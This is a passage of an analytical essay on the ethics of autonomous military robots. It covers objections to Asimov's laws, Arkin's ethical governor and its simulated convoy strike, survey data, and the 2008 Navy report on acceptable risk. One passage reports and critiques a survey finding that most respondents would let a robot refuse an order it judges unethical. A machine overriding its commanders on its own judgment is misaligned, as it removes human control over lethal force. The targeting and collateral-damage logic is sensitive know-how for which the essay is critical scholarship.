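Veruggio eventually took a firmer position on weapons. In the interview published in 2010, he and Operto discussed a "license to kill" for robots. Veruggio considered the matter too grave for any one nation to decide and wanted a chapter on robots in the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He also said that only human beings may decide the fate of other human beings. Yet on the same page he cited, with apparent approval, a recommendation that people need not approve every action of a robot in advance. The two positions are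 compatible if killing is an exception to the recommendation, but he didn't say that it was. By then, ICRAC had already called for talks on arms control.

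## Why Asimov's laws were rejected and what was proposed instead

The task force behind South Korea's robot charter was likely to start from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, as many people do when they first consider robot ethics. Asimov worked out the laws in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and first published them in the story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. In 1985 Asimov added a "Zeroth Law", which ranks above all three and forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole or to let humanity come to harm.

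Asimov used his laws to generate plots. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes Asimov's remark that their 61 words contained "just enough ambiguity" to keep supplying new stories. The laws also influenced real engineers, including the builder of the first industrial robot. The main writers on military robots who discussed the laws rejected them, but several of their objections apply equally to the rules proposed as replacements.

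### The objections

The most obvious objection is that an armed robot has to break the First Law to do its job. Lin and colleagues therefore call Asimov's laws "simply inapplicable" to the military. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, points out that nobody arms a Reaper drone with a Hellfire missile to keep people from harm. He thinks the other laws are also unsuitable for an army. The Second Law would make a robot obey anyone, including Osama bin Laden, and the Third would give a survival instinct to machines that armies send on dangerous missions because they are expendable.

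This objection applies only to Asimov's wording, which an engineer could change. The First Law could be amended to protect everyone except lawful targets, and the Second Law to require obedience only to authorised commanders. The other objections would still apply to the amended laws.

One problem with Asimov's laws is that a robot can do harm without knowing it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a robot that brings someone a glass of water full of dangerous bacteria. Asimov's remedy was to forbid only what the robot knows to be harmful, but a criminal could then divide a murder among several robots. One robot places the dynamite, another attaches a cord and a third lights it, and none of them has enough information to recognise the murder.

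Lin and colleagues conclude from this that following rules perfectly can still have terrible consequences. That's true, but the example doesn't show that rules are the problem. A robot that tried to produce the best consequences would also light the cord if it didn't know about the dynamite. The robots lack information, which no moral theory can supply. The case is also closer to war than it looks, since armies routinely use one machine to find a target and another to attack it.

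The "through inaction" clause causes a different problem. Almost everything people do carries some risk, so a robot that had to prevent all harm would never get to its own work. Lin and colleagues ask whether it should keep people away from X-ray machines because of a small risk of cancer. Asimov had seen this problem. In a 1947 story that Clarke describes, robots keep "rescuing" people whose work involves brief and fairly harmless exposure to radiation, so officials obtain robots without the clause. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall.

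Lin and colleagues give a worse, military version, in which a robot starts an automatic firing sequence and then sees a civilian wander into the line of fire. It could stop shooting, but without the inaction clause it doesn't have to. They don't consider an obvious middle course here, which is to make a robot responsible for preventing harm from whatever it has begun. The laws of war already impose a similar duty on attackers, who must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. So this objection seems to show only that Asimov drafted the clause too broadly.

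The objection about context is harder to answer. A robot following the First Law may see someone holding a knife over a fallen fighter. Lin and colleagues say that to tell whether this person is an attacker or a surgeon, the robot would need to understand a great deal about the situation, human psychology and the exceptions to its rules. The word "human" can also be abused. Singer recalls an Asimov story in which robots recognise only one group of people as human, and so commit genocide while obeying the laws.

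Rules can also conflict. In "Runaround", a robot has a weak order to approach something dangerous and a strong drive to protect itself, so it circles the danger at the distance where the two balance. Two people may give contradictory orders, or saving one person may mean harming another. Lin and colleagues ask whether rules should be hard limits or considerations to weigh against each other. Hard limits can leave a robot stuck, while a robot that weighs its rules may decide to do something they were meant to prohibit. The Zeroth Law makes this danger much larger because it allows a robot to kill individuals to save humanity. Lin and colleagues see no clear way for a robot to establish that humanity is at risk.

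Finally, engineers in 2009 had no way to build the laws into a machine. Singer quotes Rodney Brooks of iRobot, which made military robots and vacuum cleaners, saying that his robots didn't follow the laws simply because he couldn't build them in. Another roboticist, Daniel Wilson, complained that the laws were in English and asked how anyone could program that. His complaint is weaker now because developers routinely give AI systems instructions in plain English, though getting a system to follow them in every case remains difficult.

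Only the objection about killing is specific to war. The objections to obeying any human and to self-preservation also apply to civilian robots, since a bank wouldn't want its robot to obey robbers and a mining company might send an expendable machine into a collapsing tunnel. Missing information, context and conflicts between rules are problems for any short list of rules in a complicated setting. War makes them worse because the enemy will look for ways to exploit the rules and mistakes kill people. Replacing Asimov's laws with a military code therefore removes the ban on killing but leaves most of the other problems unsolved.

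### Longer lists and duties for people

Some writers tried adding laws. Lin and colleagues mention the novelist Lyuben Dilov, who proposed in 1974 that a robot must always make clear that it is a robot. Clarke produced a much fuller set of seven laws. It begins with a "Meta-Law" that a robot may not act unless its actions are subject to the laws, and ends with a ban on helping to make any robot exempt from them. In between, Clarke keeps Asimov's four laws, adds duties to obey and protect higher-ranking robots, and requires a robot to do the job it was programmed for unless a higher law forbids it.

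Lin and colleagues present this as an attempt to "update and fix" Asimov, but Clarke concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. His additional laws were ones that Asimov's stories had assumed without stating, and he wrote that the need for them "serves as a warning". Even the extended set would not always produce the right behaviour, and its length made the original problems worse.

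Asimov needed the laws to go wrong in order to have a plot, so his stories illustrate how rules can fail but not how often they would. Clarke argues more convincingly that a real set of laws would have to rest on human morality as well as engineering, and that the political process of agreeing on it would probably yield "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program. He also notes that military systems are especially hard to test for compliance because they have to work in hostile surroundings.

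In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), Robin Murphy, who worked on rescue robots, and David Woods, who studied how people and machines work together, objected that Asimov had made the robot responsible for safety, when in law a robot is a product and its owner or manufacturer is liable. After an accident, people look for whoever set the machine up wrongly or failed to stop it. Their own first law is therefore addressed to people and forbids them to deploy a robot unless the robot and those working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

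Their second law is that a robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles. It might ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. The third allows a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly. Here Murphy and Woods disagreed with Singer, who thought a survival instinct would defeat the purpose of an expendable military robot. They were puzzled that expensive bomb-disposal robots had so few reflexes, and compared them to an astronaut who has to ask mission control for permission to duck.

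*Beyond Asimov* gives good practical advice. A robot should carry a recorder, as the roboethics roadmap had also recommended, and should stop or return home when it loses its signal. Developers should ask themselves what a panel of experts would write about their professionalism after an accident. Murphy and Woods had reason to stress professionalism, since some research groups preferred to apologize afterward rather than ask permission first. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to drive a car autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the necessary permits, and was stopped in Kansas.

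As rules for weapons, Murphy and Woods's laws leave the main questions open. They require the "highest" standards of ethics, but the military debate was about what those standards should be for a machine that kills, and a defence ministry could say that it met them. They also require robots to respond to people according to their roles, which is very demanding on a battlefield, where the roles include enemy, civilian, medic and prisoner. Murphy and Woods meant their laws to be more feasible than Asimov's, but admit that they call for more capable robots. The British principles of 2010 at least contain an explicit rule on killing, although it has a very large exception.

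Singer also wanted to discuss the people behind the machines, and doubted that programming alone could make a machine moral, since morality involves intent as well as action. His short article consists mostly of questions, including what code of ethics a young roboticist could turn to, who should be allowed to own a Predator, and whether the American right to bear arms covers armed robots.

### Rules, learning and character

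Lin and colleagues thought that robots, in addition to duties for people, would need some capacity to respond to moral considerations themselves, because they expected robots to meet situations that no designer had foreseen. They drew this idea from *Moral Machines*, a book by philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen.

In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen distinguish two kinds of morality in machines. A robot is "operationally moral" if its designers have anticipated every situation it will meet and programmed a suitable response, so the designers do all the moral thinking. A robot with "functional morality" can assess the moral features of a situation for itself. Functional morality doesn't require consciousness. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the machine only has to monitor and regulate its behaviour in light of the harm it may do or the duties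 it may neglect.

One way to build such a machine is top-down: engineers choose an ethical theory and write software to apply it. Asimov's laws are a crude example. Immanuel Kant's ethics is a more serious one, requiring an agent to act only on principles that everyone could follow and never to treat people merely as means. Another option is utilitarianism, which tells an agent to choose whatever action does the most good overall. Lin and colleagues object that nobody can forecast all the effects of an action, and that a robot might not finish calculating them before it had to act. Utilitarianism can also recommend injustice, such as executing an innocent person to prevent a riot.

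The alternative is a bottom-up approach. The robot begins with few or no moral rules and learns good behaviour through trial, error and feedback, as a child does, or engineers breed successive generations of programs and keep those that behave best. Lin and colleagues note that selecting the "most moral" program still requires a non-circular definition of morality that a computer can apply. They add that these methods work well with one clear goal and less well with several, and that a neural network doesn't come with an explanation of why it chose an action. That explanation would matter a good deal to anyone investigating a war crime. A robot that learns by trial and error would also make early mistakes about whom to shoot. Training in simulation could keep those mistakes from harming anyone, but simulated battles may differ from real ones in ways that affect the robot's decisions.

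Lin and colleagues prefer a hybrid approach that combines some built-in rules with learning, modeled on virtue ethics. In this tradition, which goes back to Aristotle, morality is a matter of character more than rules, and people acquire good character through practice. Virtues also depend on a person's role, so good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman. But a true virtue must contribute to human flourishing in general, so a hitman's lack of conscience isn't one, even if it might help him do his job. Lin and colleagues recommend giving a robot a "virtuous partial character" and using it only in situations that this character can handle.

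The idea has some appeal, because people seem to learn ethics from a mixture of rules and experience. Lin and colleagues want a robot that is fierce to its enemies, helpful to its allies and reliable in telling the two apart, and that kills "the right humans and not the wrong (friendly) ones". This description oddly leaves out enemy civilians, who are neither enemies in this sense nor friends, although Lin and colleagues discuss their protection at length elsewhere. Virtue ethics is also hard for a programmer to apply. Its defenders often say that no set of rules can tell a person without virtue what to do, and a newly built robot is in roughly that position. The robot would therefore have to rely on learning from experience, and the learning methods of 2008 were far too primitive for the task.

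Allen told Dabringer in 2010 that engineers were a long way from building such hybrids. He said a chief aim of the book was to start a discussion of whether a machine with only a partial capacity for moral decisions would be better than one with none.

### The laws of war as a "proxy"

Since no robot could yet have a moral character, Lin and colleagues proposed an interim solution. Engineers would program in the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and the robot would obey them steadfastly "as a proxy for a full-fledged morality". Arkin was already working on a design with coded rules of this kind.

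They see two main advantages in the proposal. It avoids disputes about which moral theory is correct, and it avoids the difficult relationship between morality and law, because the laws of war and the rules of engagement "make clear what actions are legal and illegal for robots". The robots would also have narrow tasks, such as patrolling a border, so they wouldn't need a complete ethics. This is a sensible way to make the problem smaller. Some of the rules are also fairly clear. For example, a robot can be flatly prohibited from shooting someone it has correctly identified as a prisoner.

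But later in the same report Lin and colleagues say that the laws of war and the rules of engagement are much more complex than Asimov's laws and "leave much room for contradictory or vague imperatives". Their example is the duty to minimise harm to civilians. They ask whether an attack is forbidden if it will probably kill more civilians than fighters, or half as many civilians as fighters, and whether an army may kill one high-ranking fighter if doing so also kills five civilians or causes $10 million in unnecessary damage. They write that a robot may need specific numbers, which nobody has settled.

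It's hard to see how both passages can be right. If the rules don't determine how many civilian deaths are too many, then they don't make clear which attacks are legal, and the programmer has to decide. That is a moral decision, so the programmer faces the same argument about moral theories that the proxy was meant to avoid. Lin and colleagues had conceded this at the start of their discussion of programming. They said that the correct reading of the laws in a given case is often disputed, and that conflicts between duties will have to be judged by more general moral principles.

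The proxy is also a top-down list of rules, the approach they had just criticised for its rigidity. They had argued against Asimov's laws that military codes can't anticipate every situation and so leave much to the soldier's judgment. The same is true of the laws of war, which came from the kind of political process that Clarke expected to produce generalities. Vagueness does less damage in a code for soldiers because a person fills in the gaps case by case. A programmer would have to fill them in beforehand, and every copy of the robot would apply the same answer.

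A commander could perhaps set the missing limit on civilian deaths for each mission through the rules of engagement. This would leave the judgment to a person who knows the military situation, and it is probably the best defence of the proposal. However, proportionality depends on the military gain from each attack. A limit of five civilian deaths might be defensible for a strike on a headquarters but outrageous for one on a single sentry. The commander would therefore need to set a limit for each target, or the robot would have to judge each target's military value.

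The robot would also have to estimate how many civilians are present. Lin and colleagues give the example of a robot submarine that detects a ship thought to be carrying both enemy weapons and civilian passengers. The submarine can't easily find out how many people are inside an iron hull, and a numerical limit is of little use without that figure.

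## Arkin's design for a robot that obeys the laws of war

Under a three-year Army contract, Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed software that rates a target's importance from one to five and looks up how much civilian harm the robot may accept in attacking it. Lin and colleagues thought an armed robot might need numbers like these. Arkin's group made up its numbers for testing, but no other founding text describes a law-abiding robot in this much detail. Arkin's argument for wanting such a robot has probably had more influence than the software.

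### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

Arkin starts from the fact that soldiers still commit war crimes despite centuries of law and training. The causes he lists include revenge after heavy losses, fear, frustration with an enemy who hides among civilians, inexperience and unclear orders.

A robot doesn't have to feel fear or anger, or be built to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a stranger reach into a coat may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot could wait, because if the stranger had a grenade, the army would lose only equipment. Arkin also expected robots to eventually have better sensors and combine information faster than people can. They might avoid the human tendency, under stress, to fit new facts to an existing belief. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after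 its crew mistook the plane for an attacker. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter them.

Arkin concludes that robots could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and that if so, there is a moral duty to try to build them. The publisher of his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, advertises it with his hypothesis that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can".

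The point about self-preservation seems the strongest, since it depends on what losses an army can accept and hardly at all on progress in AI. However, a remotely operated robot has the same advantage, because its operator isn't in danger either. An unarmed robot with a camera could report crimes just as well. Several of the benefits therefore don't require a machine to decide when to fire. Arkin answers that armies were already handing more of the targeting to machines, so somebody should work out how to keep those machines within the law.

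The premise about emotion is less secure. Anger leads some soldiers to kill unlawfully, but pity stops others, and a robot would lack both. Some of the causes on Arkin's list would also remain if robots replaced soldiers. If a commander's orders are unclear, a robot's rules based on them will probably be unclear too.

### What soldiers in Iraq reported

Arkin's main evidence was a survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office. The office's Mental Health Advisory Team gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. Most questions were about stress and mental health, but some were about the treatment of non-combatants.

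About 10 per cent of the soldiers and marines surveyed reported mistreating a non-combatant, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of the whole sample thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Fifty-five per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

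These answers are alarming, but they don't measure unlawful killing. The 10 per cent figure counts a broken door the same as a beating and includes no deaths. It counts people who did such a thing at least once, so it gives no rate per patrol or firefight. The true share could be higher, since even anonymous respondents may hide what they did. The answers about reporting comrades suggest that official records miss many crimes as well.

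The survey better supports Arkin's claim about causes. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating non-combatants. But heavy combat and mental health problems were also associated with mistreatment, and a single survey can't show which of these caused it.

### The better-than-human standard

The better-than-human standard comes from Arkin's comparison of robots with soldiers. It holds that an army may use a robot once the robot breaks the laws of war no more often than human soldiers do. Lin and colleagues took up this standard in their report for the Navy, though Arkin himself hoped robots would obey the laws better than soldiers do.

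The standard is intuitive, because a civilian has little reason to prefer being shot by a person. But applying it requires a figure for how often soldiers break the law, and the Surgeon General's survey doesn't provide one. Someone would also have to choose which soldiers to compare the robot with, since a frightened recruit would be much easier to outperform than a disciplined veteran.

The total number of crimes could also rise even if the rate per engagement falls. Suppose a robot commits half as many crimes per engagement as a soldier, and its army, no longer worried about casualties, fights three times as many engagements. Civilians would then suffer one and a half times as many crimes.

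### The parts of the design

Arkin had long worked on robots that combine two kinds of control. A reactive layer directly links what the sensors detect to simple actions, and a deliberative layer makes plans. In his 2007 report, he adds four components to this design.

The ethical governor is the last check before a weapon fires. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine at a safe speed. The governor receives the action the rest of the robot selects and either passes it on or replaces it with a harmless one.

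Ethical behavioural control acts before the governor does. Engineers build the limits into each of the robot's behaviours so that it doesn't propose unlawful attacks. The governor then only has to block any unlawful attacks it still proposes.

After an attack, the ethical adaptor compares the damage with what the software had predicted. If the damage was worse, it raises a number that Arkin calls guilt. As the number passes set thresholds, the robot loses the use of one class of weapon after another, and at the maximum it can't use lethal force at all. The number doesn't fall again during the mission. This is a sensible safeguard, but it has little to do with remorse, because the number wouldn't rise if the robot killed five civilians and the software had predicted five deaths.

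Before a mission, the responsibility advisor shows the operator what the robot may and must do and requires someone to accept responsibility for it. The dispute with Sparrow is partly about whether accepting responsibility on a screen makes a person fairly answerable.

### The rule for firing

Arkin's notation is simpler than it looks. The Greek letter ρ stands for a response, meaning something the robot is about to do. C-forbidden is the set of active prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. C-obligate is the set of active obligations to use force, which come only from the rules of engagement. The governor passes a lethal response if

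(for every c in C-forbidden, ρ does not violate c) and (for at least one c in C-obligate, c requires ρ).

The robot can fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one rule requires it. Even then, the software must find a way to attack that doesn't cause too much civilian harm.

Before any of this, the robot has to identify its target. Its sensors label the target, for example as a "combatant", with a degree of certainty, and the robot may attack only if that certainty exceeds a threshold people set before the mission. Below the threshold, it can seek more information, for instance by moving closer. The threshold matters as much as the coded laws. Changing one of those laws requires special "two-key" permission, but a commander who wants the robot to shoot more could lower the threshold instead.

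The second half of the rule is odd because it lets the robot fire only when it is obliged to, whereas rules of engagement mostly specify when soldiers may fire. This is cautious, since it makes inaction the default, but it also removes the choice to spare a lawful target. The law allows a soldier to let an enemy go who is half-dressed or running away. Arkin's robot will attack that enemy if an obligation covers the target and no prohibition applies.

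### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

In one of the group's two published test scenarios, a simulated unmanned aircraft carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. It finds a small enemy convoy inside an approved "kill zone". There is a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. For the test, the group set the aircraft to propose an attack on any enemy it identified, so the governor alone determined whether an attack went ahead.

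The governor first turns the sensor data, the map and the orders into short statements, for example that the target is inside the kill zone. It checks these against the prohibitions, such as those on attacking hospitals, cultural property or anything outside the mission area, and finds no violations. It then finds an obligation, "Enemy convoys must be engaged".

The software then chooses a weapon. In the invented figures, a chain gun has a 2 per cent chance of destroying such a convoy, a Hellfire missile 20 per cent and a GBU-12 bomb 90 per cent. The software starts with the most effective weapon, the GBU-12, and tries different release positions, rejecting those where the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It finds one that spares both buildings but may kill whoever is in the taxi. The convoy's importance is two out of five, and at that level the table permits "low"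 collateral damage, so the aircraft drops the bomb.

The software works as its designers intended and avoids the worst outcomes, but it is a poor example of a robot that is more humane than a soldier. The search covers weapons and release positions but not waiting, although the convoy might have driven on or the taxi might have left. The software also keeps the most effective weapon if the harm is tolerable, and tries a smaller one only if it isn't, rather than looking for the least harmful attack overall. Arkin wanted the design to follow Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to actively try to reduce civilian deaths, even at some sacrifice to themselves. A robot that can wait, or risk failing with a smaller weapon, is well placed to follow this principle.

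The table also sets no limit on collateral damage for the most important targets, those at level five, where even "high" damage is permissible. The values are hypothetical, and an army could choose stricter ones, but it would then face the question that Lin and colleagues left open.

The other scenario involves enemy fighters at a funeral and resembles a case from July 2006, when American officers in Afghanistan declined to attack about 190 suspected Taliban at a burial. The governor blocks the attack because the fighters are near a cemetery, which the software classes as a cultural landmark. The funeral itself plays no part in the decision, so the same mourners on open ground would not have had this protection. In the convoy scenario, closeness to a hospital was not enough to stop an attack, so the prototype as coded protects a cemetery more strictly than a hospital, presumably by accident.

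### What the group built

Arkin (2009) says in his final report to the Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, that the project completed all its goals, including designing, implementing and testing the architecture. This is fair, given that the goals were about software. The governor ran in MissionLab, the laboratory's simulator, and used a simple logic program to apply the rules. The group also wrote technical reports on the adaptor and on the advisor's work before a mission.

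The group didn't build a system that could recognise a combatant. In the test scenarios, the simulator supplied targets that were already identified. Arkin acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of the research, and Sharkey attacked that assumption. The group also hadn't yet decided how to combine the robot's own observations with outside intelligence, and the convoy test used a controller without ethical behavioural control. The simulations therefore show that software can apply a few rules to facts it already has.

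Arkin described the steps in his 2007 report as "very preliminary and subject to major revision", a passage Schneier (2008) quotes in the blog post *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

### What people thought of the idea

The Army contract also paid for an online opinion survey, which Moshkina and Arkin (2007) reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. They collected 430 usable responses. Of the respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap. Another 116 had none of this experience and counted as the general public. Moshkina and Arkin advertised the survey in robotics newsletters, on discussion groups and through magazine articles, so respondents were self-selected. They also wrote to 268 state and federal politicians from Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied. The typical respondent was an American or Western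 European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology.

The survey asked whether it was acceptable to use a soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, or an autonomous robot in various roles, and then whether each should be allowed to take human life. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed.

| Use | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
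|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six roles | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |
| Taking human life, average of four situations | 68% | 56% | 33% |
| Taking human life in covert operations at home | 58% | 46% | 22% |

In the question about taking life, respondents had to assume that the killing was consistent with the laws of war, but support for an autonomous robot was still half that for a soldier. Some respondents may not have believed the assumption. If respondents did believe it, many of them objected to something other than unlawful conduct, and a robot that met the better-than-human standard would not satisfy them. When asked about ethical standards, 66 per cent wanted robots held to higher standards than soldiers, 32 per cent to the same standards and 2 per cent to lower ones.

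Fifty-nine per cent agreed that a robot could refuse an unethical order. Moshkina and Arkin took this to mean that ethical behaviour mattered more to people than keeping the robot under human control. That reads too much into the result, because the question described the order as unethical, so respondents could assume that the robot had judged correctly. They might have answered very differently if asked about a robot that refuses an order it wrongly thinks unethical.

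Seventy-seven per cent of respondents put significant blame for an autonomous robot's lethal mistakes on senior military authorities, 71 per cent on the designer and 41 per cent on the robot itself. Sixty-nine per cent thought robots would make wars easier to start. More respondents considered the risk to civilians a significant concern (67 per cent) than considered saving civilians a significant benefit (53 per cent), which fits poorly with Arkin's argument. However, 59 per cent thought sympathy might be useful in a military robot, and 49 per cent thought guilt might be.

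Moshkina and Arkin acknowledge that none of these figures represents public opinion. They considered only the roboticists' data reliable enough for statistical tests. In a separate paper on that group, they found that roboticists raised in the United States were more willing than other roboticists to use both soldiers and robots. Many of those who gave up partway through the survey stopped when the questions turned to the use of soldiers and robots in war, and Moshkina and Arkin suspected that the subject made them uncomfortable. If so, the published figures probably overstate support.

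### Arkin's later position

Arkin kept to his main argument but became more explicit about restraint. In an overview of the group's research, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner extended the case for built-in moral standards to robots that look after children and old people. In 2013, when campaigners were calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, Arkin opposed a ban as premature. He supported a moratorium instead, arguing that armies should wait until research had shown whether robots could protect non-combatants better than soldiers do.

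In 2019 Arkin and a group that included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who favours a ban, proposed a time-limited moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons that target people. Some classes of weapon might be exempt. The proposal was a compromise between people who disagreed, so it may not be exactly what Arkin would have chosen. Still, it goes further than his 2007 report, which treated the arrival of such weapons as something for engineers to prepare for.

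## The 2008 report for the US Navy

While Arkin was designing software for the Army, the Navy paid for a much broader study by Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney of California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo. Bekey had earlier founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California. Their report, *Autonomous Military Robotics*, is dated 20 December 2008 and was published in February 2009. *Autonomous Military Robotics* takes the better-than-human standard from Arkin and adds a discussion of how much danger an armed robot may pose to other people, and how anyone could assess that danger before sending the robot to war.

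### Advisers and aims

The project's consultants were Asaro, Allen and Wallach, according to the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which Lin directed. In the preface, Lin and colleagues thank John Canning of the Naval Surface Warfare Center, a Special Forces officer, and the critics Sharkey and Sparrow. They nevertheless reject Sparrow's conclusion, because they hold the commander responsible for what a robot does, and they treat Sharkey's doubts about whether robots can tell civilians from fighters as a problem that engineers may solve.

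Lin, Bekey and Abney wanted to guide research and "not to encumber" it. They had in mind genetically modified food, where they thought a failure to deal with risks early had led to a public backlash that held up progress. They were surprised that the Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* did not contain the word "ethics" and touched on risk only in one sentence about privacy. They found this understandable as public relations but short-sighted.

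This was probably a good way to interest a military sponsor in ethics. But the report treats public opposition mainly as a danger to research, something to "head off" because it "serves no one's interests". That is true only if the robots should be developed. If they killed more civilians than soldiers do, a backlash that stopped them would be in those civilians' interests.

### Two accidents

Lin and colleagues write that military robots "have already failed on the battlefield", and give two main examples. Neither is good evidence for this.

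One is the South African gun that killed nine soldiers at the army's training centre in Lohatla in October 2007. It was a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, one of eight in a line. It malfunctioned just after technicians had repaired it, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). The mounting swung 90 degrees to the left and the gun fired a short burst.

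Some people suspected the software. Defence computing specialist Richard Young told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times in earlier trials. But within a week of the accident, Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) quoted a specialist from the defence publisher Jane's who thought a mechanical failure was more likely and said "it is not a robot gone out of control".

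In January 2008 a board of inquiry agreed, finding that a part connecting a selector lever to the gearbox that turns the gun had broken (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a pin failure in another country. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the police also cleared the software and put the number of wounded at 15, not 14. Young still suspected negligence, because end-stops should have kept the gun from swinging out of its permitted arc.

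These findings were public eleven months before the date on the Navy report, but Lin and colleagues don't mention them. They used the case again in a shorter version, *Robots in War* (2009), still without the findings. A broken gearbox connection can kill people whether or not a computer aims the gun, so the accident shows the need for good maintenance and candid suppliers more than the risks of autonomy.

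Their other example is SWORDS, the tracked robot with a machine gun. They cite The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008), which based its story on a remark by Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems. Fahey had told a robotics conference that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". Popular Mechanics, which first published the remark, later explained that Fahey was answering an audience question, and that his answer was vague and didn't say when the gun had moved. The blog opswarfare (2008) quotes this clarification.

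Foster-Miller, the manufacturer of SWORDS, knew of three uncommanded movements by the robots, according to Gizmodo. The causes were a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a burnt-out motor that let a robot slide back down a hill. The company's spokeswoman also pointed out, in *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), that SWORDS was not autonomous.

The three SWORDS robots stayed in Iraq, but the Army kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags. In *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, Magnuson quotes Fahey as saying that the gun had never fired by itself but "everybody lost confidence in it". Fahey blamed an urgent order that had sped up development without thorough engineering, and feared that one very bad incident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years. The SWORDS case therefore supports the Navy report's warning against haste.

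### Acceptable risk

Lin and colleagues define risk as the probability of harm. War complicates the usual approach to risk because an army tries to increase the danger to its enemy, within legal limits. To decide which risks are acceptable, the authors take five factors from a business ethics textbook by Joseph DesJardins and ask who should apply them.

The first factor is consent. Second-hand smoke is more objectionable than smoking, even if the risk is smaller, because the passive smoker didn't choose it. With a military robot, the report argues that only the chain of command, not the civilians nearby, consents to the risk of misconduct.

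The next factor is informed consent, which concerns whether an army must tell people about the danger. The army need not warn enemy troops, because surprise is a legitimate tactic. Its own soldiers have no general right to safety from its weapons, although commanders should keep that danger small. Lin and colleagues say that civilians have no right to know their level of risk, and that telling an enemy's civilians about the risk of collateral damage "could well be seen as an act of terrorism".

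This goes too far. The laws of war require an attacker to give civilians effective advance warning of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. The warning does not have to describe the weapon, but telling civilians about a danger is clearly not terrorism in itself.

The third factor is the affected population. Civilians should not have to bear the same risks as soldiers, so "Autonomous Military Robotics" raises serious moral objections to any robot that poses a higher risk of collateral damage than human soldiers do.

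The fourth, seriousness, is how bad the harm would be. Soldiers may lawfully kill each other, so the authors do not object in principle to a lethal robot, but they would condemn an automated torture device. The harm to civilians must be no more serious than the collateral damage human soldiers ordinarily cause.

The fifth is probability, which people often confuse with seriousness. A large asteroid strike on Earth would be catastrophic but is very unlikely. A good weapon is very likely to harm the enemy and unlikely to harm anyone else.

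It is odd that the report starts with consent but concludes that the people most in need of protection need not give it. Without a consent requirement, the other factors mostly amount to the better-than-human standard.

The report considers three standards for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The first is each individual's good-faith judgment, but civilians have no choice about the risk and people's fears vary a great deal. The second is what a fair and informed member of the relevant community would think, but the report expresses doubt that a robot could apply such a judgment in the field. It adopts the third, an objective standard based on evidence and expert testimony, partly because people are bad at estimating risk. It concedes that what counts as acceptable is partly a social matter and suggests a survey of what Americans have believed about it, although the civilians in most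 danger from an American robot would mostly live in other countries.

### The first-generation problem

An objective standard needs evidence, and the most direct evidence would be a record of accidents. Lin and colleagues describe a "first-generation problem", which is that nobody knows what errors a robot will make until it has made them. A software company can repair a flawed program after selling it, but with an armed robot, they write, "we may paradoxically need to use the first deaths" to measure the risk. A remote off switch doesn't solve this, because the operator would use it only after something had gone wrong.

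*Autonomous Military Robotics: Risk, Ethics, and Design* proposes testing robots in stages. A robot would start in artificial surroundings without people, pass a series of increasingly difficult tests, and meet civilians only at the end. The report accepts that the robot might still make horrible mistakes, but would allow an army to deploy it as soon as extensive testing indicated that its mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's.

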